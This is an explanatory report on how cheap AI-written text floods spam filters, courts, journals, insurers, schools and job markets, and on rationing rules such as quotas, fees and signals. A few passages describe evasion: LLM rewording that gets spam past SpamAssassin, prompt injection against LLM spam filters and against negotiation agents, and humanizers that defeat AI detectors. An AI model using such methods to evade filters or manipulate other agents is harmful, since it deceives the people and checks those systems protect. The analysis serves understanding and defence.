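Barracuda's 51% figure covers only spam that the company had already detected, so despite the article's title, it doesn't measure how much of the spam in people's inboxes comes from AI. If AI-written messages get past Barracuda's filters more often than human-written ones, 51% is too low for spam as a whole. The figure also doesn't show whether the total amount of spam has risen. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer errors than the human-written ones, and some were reworded versions of one another, but they conveyed no more urgency. Spammers seem to have used AI mainly to improve the messages they were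 already sending.

Rewording spam with a language model can defeat filters that rely on the text. In experiments, SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, classified up to 73.7% of the reworded spam as legitimate. Replacing words from a dictionary got at most 0.4% past it. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) similarly finds that AI-written phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) resembles legitimate mail more closely than older phishing does. In the naive Bayes example, if every word is as common in spam as in ordinary mail, the words don't change the odds that a message is spam.

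Yet rewriting every message may not be profitable. In the SpamAssassin experiment, it cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 per million. That is more than 200 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per million emails, although AI has become much cheaper since. A bulk spammer would do better to write a few hundred versions and send each to many people. This would fit the reworded messages in Barracuda's data.

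AI seems more valuable to criminals when they use it to research their targets. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers used web searches to collect information about 7,700 participants and had AI write emails tailored to them. People clicked on these almost three times as often as on generic phishing messages, which did equally well whether a person or AI had written them. Personalisation cost very little, so criminals can now send large numbers of messages that would once have taken someone hours of research. Not every click leads to a theft, but each victim may lose far more than the $100 that Storm's customers tried to spend.

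Filters can use language models too. A language model can recognise the same request in different words, so replacing words with synonyms helps spammers less. But a spammer may be able to use prompt injection against the filter, as one contestant did against opposing agents in the MIT negotiation tournament. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* notes that researchers have done little work on how well such filters withstand deliberate attacks.

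Simpler filters may still be good enough in some cases. The filter in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) caught AI-written phishing, but the test covered only 88 messages. The researchers had generated about 300 with ChatGPT and Llama and kept only the convincing ones. The models' safeguards had spoiled many of the others, but criminals can use models without those safeguards.

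None of these experiments shows how much more AI-written spam reaches people at a large provider, which checks the sender as well as the text. A provider could measure this by having people label random samples of delivered messages from before and after ChatGPT's release, then comparing the share of spam.

### Assistants that answer for the receiver

Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, is not very worried about AI-written spam as long as it remains text, but he is more concerned about cheap voice cloning, according to Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. Phone calls are harder to filter than email because nobody can examine what a caller says until someone answers.

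A call-screening assistant answers calls from unknown callers, asks who they are and why they are calling, and shows the answers to the phone's owner, who decides whether to pick up. Google introduced one on its Pixel phones in 2018, and Apple added a similar feature to the iPhone in 2025. Screening stops simple recorded calls, but it also takes a few seconds of human callers' time, and a hospital calling from an unfamiliar number may hang up. An AI caller can answer the questions and make up a plausible reason for calling.

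Some assistants try to keep scammers talking. In 2017 Netsafe, an online safety organisation in New Zealand, launched a chatbot called Re:scam that replied to scammers to waste their time. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a newer system that does this with a language model.

Wasting scammers' time can work because most scams need much more labour than bulk advertising. Suppose a scammer spends an hour on each person who replies, and one in ten sends $500. The scammer earns $50 an hour. If chatbots send nine fake replies for every real one, this falls to $5. But if the scammer also uses AI to handle the replies, the extra conversations add only a small computing cost. Two programs could then talk to each other for hours without taking up any more of anyone's time.

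### What carries over to hiring and bargaining

Email shares the main features of the hiring loop. Messages cost little to send, senders learn to imitate whatever gets through the filter, and receivers then rely more on the sender's history. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly gave tailored letters less weight and past reviews more. In both cases, legitimate newcomers struggle because they have no history.

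Email providers can learn about a sender much faster than employers can learn about an applicant. A bulk sender may reach thousands of people in an hour, and some of them will report the message as spam. An employer may need months to find out whether a new employee is good, and learns almost nothing about the people it rejects. If employers shared a blocklist of applicants, one employer's mistake could keep an innocent person out of many jobs. A bad hire or a wrongly rejected application can also matter for years, while a missed spam message takes seconds to delete.

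Authentication is easier to transfer to hiring. Checking identities would help employers such as The Markup catch impostors and make it harder for one person to apply under many names. But employers can't use it to judge which of two real applicants is better at the job, and both applicants can still use a language model to polish their letters.

In bargaining, the two sides often want to reach each other, but sellers have long had reasons to keep out buyers' software. Dalvi and colleagues noted in 2004 that online merchants kept changing their websites to block programs that compared prices. Car dealers today may ignore messages from buyers' agents because they can't tell which ones come from serious buyers. A company that negotiates for thousands of people could build a reputation with dealers, much as a bulk sender does with email providers. CarEdge's program writes from throwaway addresses,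 which protects its users from unwanted calls but makes it harder for the company to build that reputation. If CarEdge signed the messages, dealers could see how often its enquiries led to a sale and decide whether to answer.

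## Case reports from magazines, courts, schools and insurers

In Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue that the effort of writing used to limit submissions to a manageable number. AI has removed that limit for newspapers, lawmakers, courts, academic journals and many others. Some have stopped accepting submissions, and others use AI to sort what they receive.

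Schneier and Sanders see benefits in some of these contests. Wealthy people have long hired others to write for them, and AI offers similar help to nearly everyone. A citizen who uses it to write to a legislator gets help that richer people already had, while a lobbyist who uses it to send letters in other people's names misrepresents the public. Schneier and Sanders distinguish such uses by whether they spread power or concentrate it. This helps separate fair uses from fraud, but it doesn't account for congestion, since honest letters take as long to read as fake ones.

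Their evidence is a list of examples, which can show that something happens and how, but not how often. Failures are also more likely than successes to become examples, because a magazine whose filter for AI-written stories works has no incident to report. In February 2023, news organisations around the world reported that the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had closed to submissions because of AI-written stories. It reopened the next month, and two years later its editor, Neil Clarke, wrote a post about how it had managed this so that he had an explanation to point people to. The closure also has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, which reprints Clarke's first post on the problem, *A Concerning Trend* (2023).

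People publicize successes when they have something to sell, as some companies that write insurance appeals do. Official records of every lawsuit or claim are less selective, but they rarely show who used AI.

### A magazine that reopened

Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, so a sale earns between $120 and $2,640. Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, quotes Clarke's observation that AI-written stories mostly went to well-paying magazines that were always open to submissions, because websites about making money from writing recommended them. Good e-Reader reports that Clarkesworld received 700 stories by people and 500 by machines in February 2023. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, overstate the increase when they write that the magazine was getting five times its usual number of submissions, since 500 on top of 700 is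 an increase of about 70%.

*2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the magazine received 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding AI-written stories that led to bans. The monthly average was about 130 higher than in 2024. Suspicious stories rose by about the same number a month, so they account for practically all the growth.

Clarke wrote a program that moves suspicious stories to a separate queue. Only he reads that queue, while the other readers work through the rest. He bans an author only when he is certain. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and marks the author for closer checking next time. When the program wrongly flags a story, the writer waits between a few hours and a couple of weeks longer for a reply. Clarke has published some of these stories. The system has handled surges much worse than the one that closed the magazine.

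The harm so far has been the closure, a lot of extra work for Clarke, and the postponement of plans to invite stories in other languages. The magazine accepted slightly more stories in 2025 than in 2024, so there is no sign that it has run short of good ones. But Clarke can't count the AI-written stories he fails to recognise, and submissions are shifting from wholly to partly AI-written. Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor can keep telling AI writing from human writing. They expect magazines that want only human work to end up accepting stories only from authors they trust, which would shut out the new writers Clarke does the extra reading for.

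### People suing without a lawyer

Federal courts in the United States can't close when too many people file lawsuits. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before AI. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. Growth was strongest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and nearly absent in areas such as patent law.

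Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, to check whether people were using AI. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints filed by lawyers and underrepresents people without lawyers, so the share flagged among people without lawyers may be higher.

A critic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* (2026) suggests rising consumer debt as another possible cause, and notes that filings without a lawyer grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, during and after the Great Recession. Debt may explain part of the recent rise, but at 79% that rise is much larger than the earlier one.

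The courts have more to read. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing, during the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, cases involving someone without a lawyer produced 158% more entries per court than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, so most of the increase came from more cases.

In cases where everyone had a lawyer, entries per case rose by 23%. Shah and Levy warn that an arms race between litigants may be starting, with each side filing more because the other does. But the lawyers in these cases weren't facing opponents who had replaced a lawyer with AI. Lawyers and people without lawyers may simply both be writing more because AI makes it easier. To show escalation, researchers would have to check whether one side files more after the other does within individual cases.

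Federal chief judge Patrick Schiltz has called the surge an existential threat, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. Yet Shah and Levy found that cases without a lawyer take no longer to resolve than they did before the pandemic. Judges could be keeping up by working longer hours or by giving each case less attention, but neither would show up in the records.

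The rise in settlements is the best evidence of improved access to justice. Among cases brought by people without lawyers that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Dismissals by a judge also rose, from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If plaintiffs who settle usually get something, many more people without lawyers are now gaining from going to court. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

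Some of these settlements may have little to do with justice. If defending a lawsuit costs $20,000 and the plaintiff will accept $5,000, a company saves money by paying even if the claim is baseless. The payment only moves money from one side to the other, but the time and money both sides spend on legal work are used up. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a count by a law firm that represents employers, which found that employment lawsuits filed without a lawyer rose by 49% in a year.

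*The New Pro Se* found that judges dismissed complaints that appeared to be AI-written more often than other complaints, and it found no sign that the people who filed them won more often. Shah and Levy found little change in the mix of outcomes for all cases without a lawyer. The two results are compatible, because only about 14% of the recent complaints in *The New Pro Se* looked AI-written. If judges dismissed 70% of those and 60% of the rest, the overall rate would rise only to 61.4%. The higher dismissal rate does not prove that AI weakens a case, since people with weak cases may be more likely to use it. Many of the flagged complaints came from first-time filers.

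AI also cites court decisions that don't exist. 404 Media used a database of 1,353 cases in which people were caught misusing AI in court, 804 of them involving people without a lawyer. Even if all 804 had come from federal courts in fiscal 2025, they would make up only about 2% of those courts' cases without a lawyer that year, though the database leaves out misuse that nobody noticed.

Courts have been slower than litigants to use AI. Schneier and Sanders report that some court systems use it to sort cases, but Shah and Levy write that current guidance forbids American federal judges to draft opinions with it. Litigants could therefore keep escalating while judges still have to read everything. Joshua Levy told 404 Media that AI may widen access to the courts and also lengthen the queue.

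### Denied claims and AI-written appeals

American health insurers were early to adopt AI. Doctors and patients ask insurers to approve a treatment in advance or to pay for it afterwards, and can appeal a refusal. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning. The uses ranged from reviewing claims to running programmes for people with chronic diseases, so the figure doesn't show how many refusals come from software.

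Many insurers don't document how accurate their models are, according to Stanford HAI, a university research institute. Its researchers fear that cheaper reviews could worsen a process already known for wrongful refusals. One of them, Michelle Mello, warns in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that a model trained on past decisions may repeat their mistakes. But she says the team also found "real positives".

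So far there is no clear sign that AI has raised the overall number of insurance refusals. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, about the same as in previous years. The data cover only treatment that patients had already received, so they would not show an increase in refusals to approve treatment in advance.

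Most people never appeal an insurance denial. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* (2026) describes two services that make appealing easier. Claimable charges $50 per case and says about three in four of its users get the denial reversed. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, writes appeal letters for free. The table compares Claimable's figure with two others. The Medicare Advantage row covers privately run plans for older Americans, and its figures come from IntuitionLabs, a technology company that cites KFF.

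| Appeals | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval in advance, 2024 | 11.5% | 81%, fully or partly |
| Claimable's users | Unknown | About 75% |

Claimable's success rate is more than twice that of HealthCare.gov appeals but slightly below that of Medicare Advantage appeals, most of which probably came from doctors and patients without such a service. Claimable handles only 28 conditions and may have picked those where appeals tend to succeed. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* finds, for example, that patients rarely win when they ask an independent reviewer to make Medicare cover GLP-1 drugs, which include popular treatments for diabetes and obesity.

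Individual successes are just as hard to interpret. iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) describes a woman who lost two appeals for an attention-disorder drug and won the third after sending a state insurance regulator an 11-page letter from Counterforce Health. If the earlier appeals went only to her insurer, the change of reviewer may have mattered more than the letter. Researchers could test the effect of AI-written letters by giving them to a random half of patients. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (2026), Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues had reviewers grade ChatGPT's letters but didn't test whether insurers accepted them.

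When a patient has already had the treatment, a successful appeal mostly transfers money from the insurer. Making appeals easier to file could still raise welfare by making wrongful refusals less profitable. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $1,000 each, and each appeal costs it $200 to process. If ten patients appeal and win, it keeps $988,000. If 500 do, it keeps only $400,000 and has more reason to decide correctly the first time. That incentive weakens if the insurer also automates its handling of appeals, because each one then costs less to process. A successful appeal can do more good when the patient hasn't had the treatment yet, because they may otherwise go without it.

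AI could also prevent some disputes. In the HealthCare.gov data, 25% of the reasons insurers gave for refusals were administrative, such as missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. Software that completes a claim correctly at the start can save both sides a lot of work, since *Variation in medical claim denials* (2026) finds that 46% to 73% of initial refusals were later overturned, depending on the insurer and the type of care.

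### Student essays and AI detectors

Teachers and admissions officers often want to know whether a student wrote an essay unaided, even when the essay is good. In a 2026 survey of British undergraduates, 94% used generative AI for assessed work and 12% put AI-written text directly into it, up from 3% in 2024. These figures come from *AI detectors and the fairness gap* by Do, who runs an education technology company.

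Tewari (2025), in *It’s starting to look like we’ll never come up with a good*, describes three kinds of detector for AI-written text:

- A trained classifier learns from many examples of human and AI writing, much as a spam filter does. It becomes less accurate when new models write differently.
- A statistical test measures how predictable a text is to a language model, since AI tends to choose likely words. It works best when the tester has access to the model that wrote the text.
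- A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its model's word choices. Anyone with the right key can check for it, but only if the company has cooperated.

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if most students are honest. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 2% of the human-written ones. It flags 90 AI-written essays and 18 human-written ones, so one in six of the 108 students under suspicion did nothing wrong. If AI wrote only ten of the essays, the same detector would flag nine of them and about 20 human-written ones, so more than two-thirds of the accusations would be false.

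The best detectors now do better than this on human writing. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT and on texts by three leading AI models of the time. The models either wrote from a short prompt or imitated a particular author after reading five samples.

| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed, short prompt | AI text missed, imitating an author |
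|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

A detector that makes no errors in 495 passages could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.6%. Vanderbilt University ran around 75,000 papers a year through Turnitin's detector, so that rate would mean up to 450 false flags a year. Vanderbilt stopped using the tool after calculating that Turnitin's reported 1% error rate would mean about 750, as Do recounts.

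Do also cites a test of seven older detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers. This may no longer be true of the best tools. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) checked applications to an American master's programme from before ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the applicants and Pangram from 0.3%, with no sign of more errors for international applicants. But not every teacher uses the best tools, and in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that a free open-source detector flagged up to 78% of human text.

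### Disguised text and honest editing

Students can also buy "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested one on abstracts of academic papers. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When an AI model only polished an abstract's wording, they flagged 38% to 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the abstract's age. After the humanizer rewrote the AI versions, they flagged fewer than 4%.

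A student who asks AI to tidy up an essay may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole thing and then disguises it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the polishing prompt asked the model to make the prose sound more human, not just to correct the grammar. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made sense. Even so, a detector that catches careless users but misses determined ones gives students a reason to buy a humanizer. The Decoder reports that in Jabarian and Imas's tests a year earlier, humanizers weakened GPTZero and Originality.ai, while Pangram did best overall. Pangram's failure against a different humanizer in 2026 suggests that any detector could lose its lead.

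Several students have successfully challenged accusations of using AI. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown got a failing grade overturned. In January 2026 a New York court overturned a finding against a student at Adelphi University because the university had relied too heavily on Turnitin and denied the student a proper appeal, according to the Chinese news site DoNews. Turnitin warns that its score should not be the "sole basis" for punishing a student, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*.

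These cases show that universities have punished students on inadequate evidence. They don't prove that every student wrote unaided. They also don't show how often accusations are wrong, because students who accept a punishment, rightly or wrongly, seldom make the news. Recruiters who reject real people on suspicion of using AI leave even less of a record, because applicants usually have no right to appeal.

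Suspicion can also hurt applicants who are never formally accused. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied forbade AI but didn't use detectors. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that appeared to be mainly AI-written. AI improved the essays, especially their grammar and style. Yet in 2023 and 2024, applicants who used it were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than similar applicants who didn't. Isley and colleagues compared applicants on hundreds of characteristics, but the two groups may still have differed in other ways.

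Admissions officers at the programme recognised AI writing more reliably than the Dutch recruiters, who did no better than chance. Given one AI-written essay and one human-written essay, the officers would pick out the AI-written one about 70% of the time, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected. If applicants knew this, fewer might use AI. Those who do may not expect a penalty, or may think the hours saved are worth it.

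Karr and colleagues, like Do, recommend looking at a student's drafts and asking the student to explain the work before deciding anything. In the example with 1,000 essays, spending half an hour with each of the 108 flagged students would take 54 hours. Talking to all 1,000 would take 500 hours, but it would also reach the ten students whose AI-written essays the detector missed.

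## Limits, fees and other rules for rationing attention

Journals and employers can restrict how much each person sends instead of trying to work out who used AI. A rationing rule is a limit, fee or test that restricts how many requests reach a receiver. Several journals and conferences introduced such rules in 2026, and job markets had others long before ChatGPT.

### Five papers and two slots

Suppose a researcher has written five papers and a journal allows each author two submissions. A weak paper would take a slot a better one could use, so the researcher sends the best two. The journal gets this selection without reading the other three or finding out whether AI wrote any of them.

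Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, works out how much such a quota improves what reviewers read. In the model, each paper has a value between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Ranked from worst to best, an author's five papers are worth 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6 on average. The best two therefore average 0.75, while all five average 0.5. With M papers and K slots, the papers an author sends have an average value of

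1 − (K + 1) ÷ (2 × (M + 1)).

If AI lets the author write ten such papers instead of five, the best two average 0.86, and the journal still receives only two because of the limit. The extra papers give the author more to choose from, whereas without a limit they would add to congestion. If the new papers are all bad, the author leaves them out and the journal is no worse off, although the author has wasted the time spent writing them.

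Authors only need to know which of their papers are better, not how good each one is, which helps because many authors are overconfident. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference in which the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, though only about 25% of papers got in. But at another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

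Authors with a submission quota will choose the papers they most expect to succeed. If reviewers are easily impressed by polish, those may be each author's most polished papers instead of the best ones.

### A fee that admits the same number

A journal could instead charge for each submission, so that authors send only papers that seem worth the fee. In the same model, suppose the fee deters everyone from sending papers worth less than 0.6. Two-fifths of papers are worth more than that, so authors still send two of their five papers on average. The papers sent are worth 0.8 on average, compared with 0.75 under the quota.

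The fee does better than the quota because it lets the number of submissions vary between authors. Suppose one author's papers are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and another's are worth 0.65, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a quota of two papers each, they submit four in total. With a fee that also leads to four submissions, the first author submits three and the second submits one, so a paper worth 0.7 replaces one worth 0.5.

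This advantage shrinks if the same fee burdens some authors more than others, perhaps because only some universities reimburse it. The table divides authors into two equal groups and adjusts the fee so that authors still send two papers each on average.

| Burden of the fee on the second group | Papers sent per author, first and second group | Average value with the fee | Average value with the quota |
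|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the first | 2 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Twice as great | 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three times as great | 3.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

In the bottom row, the first group sends many mediocre papers while the second holds back good ones. Lawford proves that the quota does at least as well as the fee when

σ² + 2γ ≥ K(M − K) ÷ (M²(M + 1)).

Here σ² is the variance of authors' cut-offs. An author's cut-off is how good a paper must be, within that author's own range, before the author pays to send it. The covariance γ is positive if authors whose papers are generally better also have higher cut-offs. With five papers and two slots, the right-hand side is 0.04. In the middle row, the cut-offs are 0.4 and 0.8, so their variance is also 0.04 and the two rules tie.

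Suppose that in this row the second group's papers are each worth 0.1 more than before, and its authors still send only one of their five. The quota then does better than the fee, 0.80 to 0.775, because the fee discourages the group with the better papers. If the first group has the better papers instead, the fee does better, 0.825 to 0.80. So fees work best where the people who can most easily pay also have the most to offer.

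When papers become easier to write, a submission fee can exclude more authors. As authors produce more papers, the journal has to raise the fee to keep the number of submissions constant. In one of Lawford's examples, the fee is 1.5 times as burdensome to half the authors, and the journal wants an average of two papers per author. Once everyone has 12 papers to choose from, the more burdened half submits nothing. Reviewers also get better papers on average under a quota than under the fee (0.88 against 0.83).

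These comparisons measure the value of what reviewers read, not welfare. They leave out the time spent on papers that authors never submit, the resources needed to run each rule, and what happens when authors send their other papers elsewhere.

### What journals and conferences have tried

Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online repository, usually before any journal has reviewed them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

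On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. It received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the limit, but a limit of two doesn't reduce submissions from people who send only one or two papers, or stop new people from submitting. Suppose 30,000 people send one paper each and 1,000 send ten each. The limit cuts the total from 40,000 to 32,000, but if another 10,000 people start sending one each, the total rises to 42,000.

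Co-authors can also take turns submitting papers. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone who wrote it. A group of ten researchers could therefore submit 20 papers a month without anyone using a fake identity.

Other limits count every author on a paper, and some venues have turned to fees:

| Venue | Rule |
|---|---|
| STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference | Five submissions per author |
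| ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference | 20 submissions per author, plus a stricter limit on papers by newcomers |
| The Accounting Review | Eight first-round submissions per author in any 24 months |
| Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory | From 2027, three submissions per author a year, with at most two rejected without review |
| California Management Review | A submission fee since September 2026 |

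STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 had 1,665, despite the limit of five per author. A limit can only reduce submissions from people who would otherwise exceed it, and the number of authors may also have grown.

California Management Review already limited submissions when it introduced its fee. Lawford reports that the journal had found the limits insufficient and cited a sharp rise in manuscripts as a reason for charging. The two rules can work together, since a fee discourages people below the limit from submitting weak papers, while the limit stops a rich or careless author from sending dozens. The fee is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

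The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has published unusually clear figures on whom its submission limits affect. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and none had more than 20 accepted. The other rule allows each author only one paper with no author experienced enough to review. About a fifth of submissions had no such author. The conference rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on its programme committee. Some of the papers without an experienced author were nevertheless excellent.

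Around 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer came from authors who had submitted several. These papers made up only about 8% of all submissions, and the rule would still have admitted some of them, so it would not have cut the previous year's total by much. The organisers expect the share to be far higher for 2027.

The newcomer rule can hurt capable people from other fields and beginners with several good papers. Experienced researchers could also sell the use of their names, because adding one of them to a paper exempts it from the one-paper limit. The organisers acknowledge this risk and say they are watching for such "gift authorships". The limit of 20 at least prevents one person from lending their name to hundreds of papers.

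### Fees, waivers and papers that go elsewhere

A journal that charges a submission fee can exempt authors who can't afford it. Management Science's *Submission Fee FAQ* (2025) announces a fee to support checks on data and code, not to reduce the number of papers. The journal's *Submission Fee Waivers* offers exemptions to authors from poorer countries and to anyone in financial hardship, without verifying the claim at submission. This protects honest authors who have little money, but someone who submits large numbers of AI-written papers can claim hardship each time. A fee intended to control volume would therefore need some check on waivers.

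A journal can introduce a fee or quota on its own, but the papers it keeps out may go to its competitors. If three journals each allow two submissions per author, an author with five papers can still submit them all, and the same experts may end up reviewing them. A shared quota would prevent this, but journals would have to agree on how to count submissions and identify authors.

Limits also do more harm at a repository than at a selective journal, because a repository exists to make results available quickly. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits the flow of science to suit moderators' time rather than how much science people do. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up one of an author's two submissions for the month. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. A temporary limit is easier to justify than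 a permanent one, since researchers who use AI well may soon have more than two good papers a month.

### Signals of interest that people can't send to everyone

Employers want to know which applicants would take the job, as well as which could do it. With AI writing the letters, an applicant can tell each of 100 employers that it is their first choice. If each applicant can send only two official signals of interest, an employer who receives one can again believe that the applicant is interested.

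The American Economic Association introduced a signalling system in 2006 for people with new doctorates. Each candidate can signal interest to at most two employers through the association. The signals are free, but sending one to an employer leaves one fewer for the others. In *The Job Market for New Economists* (2010), Coles, Cawley and colleagues estimate that a signal raised the chance of an interview by about 7 percentage points. The estimate comes from a survey rather than a randomised trial, so part of the increase may reflect candidates choosing employers that were likely to interview them anyway.

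Signals are most useful to an employer that suspects its best applicants will take better offers elsewhere. Suppose it can interview only ten people. If it picks the ten strongest and each has a 5% chance of accepting an offer, it will probably hire nobody. It would do better to interview ten slightly weaker applicants who have signalled interest and who each have a 40% chance of accepting.

American medical graduates often apply to dozens of residencies, the training posts that follow medical school. In the 2020–21 season, ear, nose and throat programmes let each applicant signal special interest in five programmes. Pletcher and colleagues (2022) found that applicants got interviews at 58% of the programmes they had signalled and 14% of the others. The researchers also asked each applicant which programme they would have signalled next, and 23% of those programmes offered an interview. The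 gap between 58% and 23% is better evidence of the signal's effect because applicants liked these programmes almost equally, but some of it could still come from differences in how well applicants suited the programmes.

Some specialties later allowed many more signals, such as orthopaedic surgery, which gave applicants 30. With so many, a programme can reasonably ignore applicants who haven't signalled it, and the signals start to work like a limit on applications. Applicants without good advisers may suffer most, because they can waste signals on programmes that would have interviewed them anyway or never would have.

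*Propose with a Rose?* (Lee and Niederle, 2015) reports an experiment with scarce signals on a South Korean dating site. Participants could ask up to ten people for a date and attach a virtual rose to some requests. Most had two roses, while a randomly chosen fifth had eight. A rose raised the chance of acceptance by about a fifth, which would turn a 15% chance into 18%. The increase came from recipients who were less sought-after than the sender, probably because they would otherwise have doubted that the request was serious.

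People with eight roses also had more of their requests accepted. Some of those extra acceptances may otherwise have gone to people with two roses, since a person who accepts one date has less time for others. If everyone had eight roses for ten requests, a rose would be a weak sign of whom the sender preferred.

These signals are useful against AI-written flattery, but they don't show ability, since a weak applicant can be as enthusiastic as a strong one. They also need a central body to count them. An employer that asks applicants whether it is among their top two will hear "yes" from nearly all of them. The economists' association and the residency system can enforce a limit because they know who their applicants are. On a job board that lets anyone open an account, some people would open several and send far more than two signals.

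### Limits on applications

A job board could also limit how many applications each person sends. With two job seekers for every opening and 50 applications from each, an application has a 1% chance of success. A limit of ten per person raises this to 5%. The average person has a 50% chance of getting a job in both cases, but with the limit, applicants and recruiters do a fifth of the work. The limit may also lead to better matches, because people have to choose the jobs that suit them.

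Applicants may feel shut out by a limit on applications if they don't know that everyone else faces the same one. Anyone who evades the limit gains at others' expense. For example, if the limit is ten per account, someone with five accounts could send 50 applications. A job board that imposes a limit alone may lose users to another board, so the rule works better on a dominant platform or across several.

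An employer can instead act alone by limiting applications to its own vacancy. *Reducing Congestion in Labor Markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) reports an experiment on an online labour market that limited applications to randomly chosen job posts. A post stopped taking applications at the limit, but the employer could reopen it. These posts received fewer applications, with no clear harm to hiring or match quality. Since the employers lost little, the time that applicants and recruiters saved was probably a welfare gain.

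The experiment didn't show what happens when applicants have programs that apply the moment a job appears. At the average rate The Markup received applications, a limit of 50 would have closed its vacancy after about an hour and a half, and many of the first 50 would probably have come from automated tools. People who check job boards after work would have been too late. They would have had a reason to buy a tool of their own, so a limit meant to ease congestion could escalate competition to apply first.

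The employer could remove the reward for speed by collecting applications for a week and drawing 50 at random, but this would reward applying under false names. With 400 applications, each has a 12.5% chance of being drawn, but someone who sends ten under different names has about a 74% chance that at least one is drawn.

### Requiring a person's time

Fake identities can defeat most of these limits, so some institutions now ask newcomers to prove who they are or find someone to vouch for them. Since January 2026, first-time arXiv submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An email address from a university or research institute used to be enough. The new rule makes it harder to submit papers under many fake names, but it also hinders real researchers who know nobody in their field.

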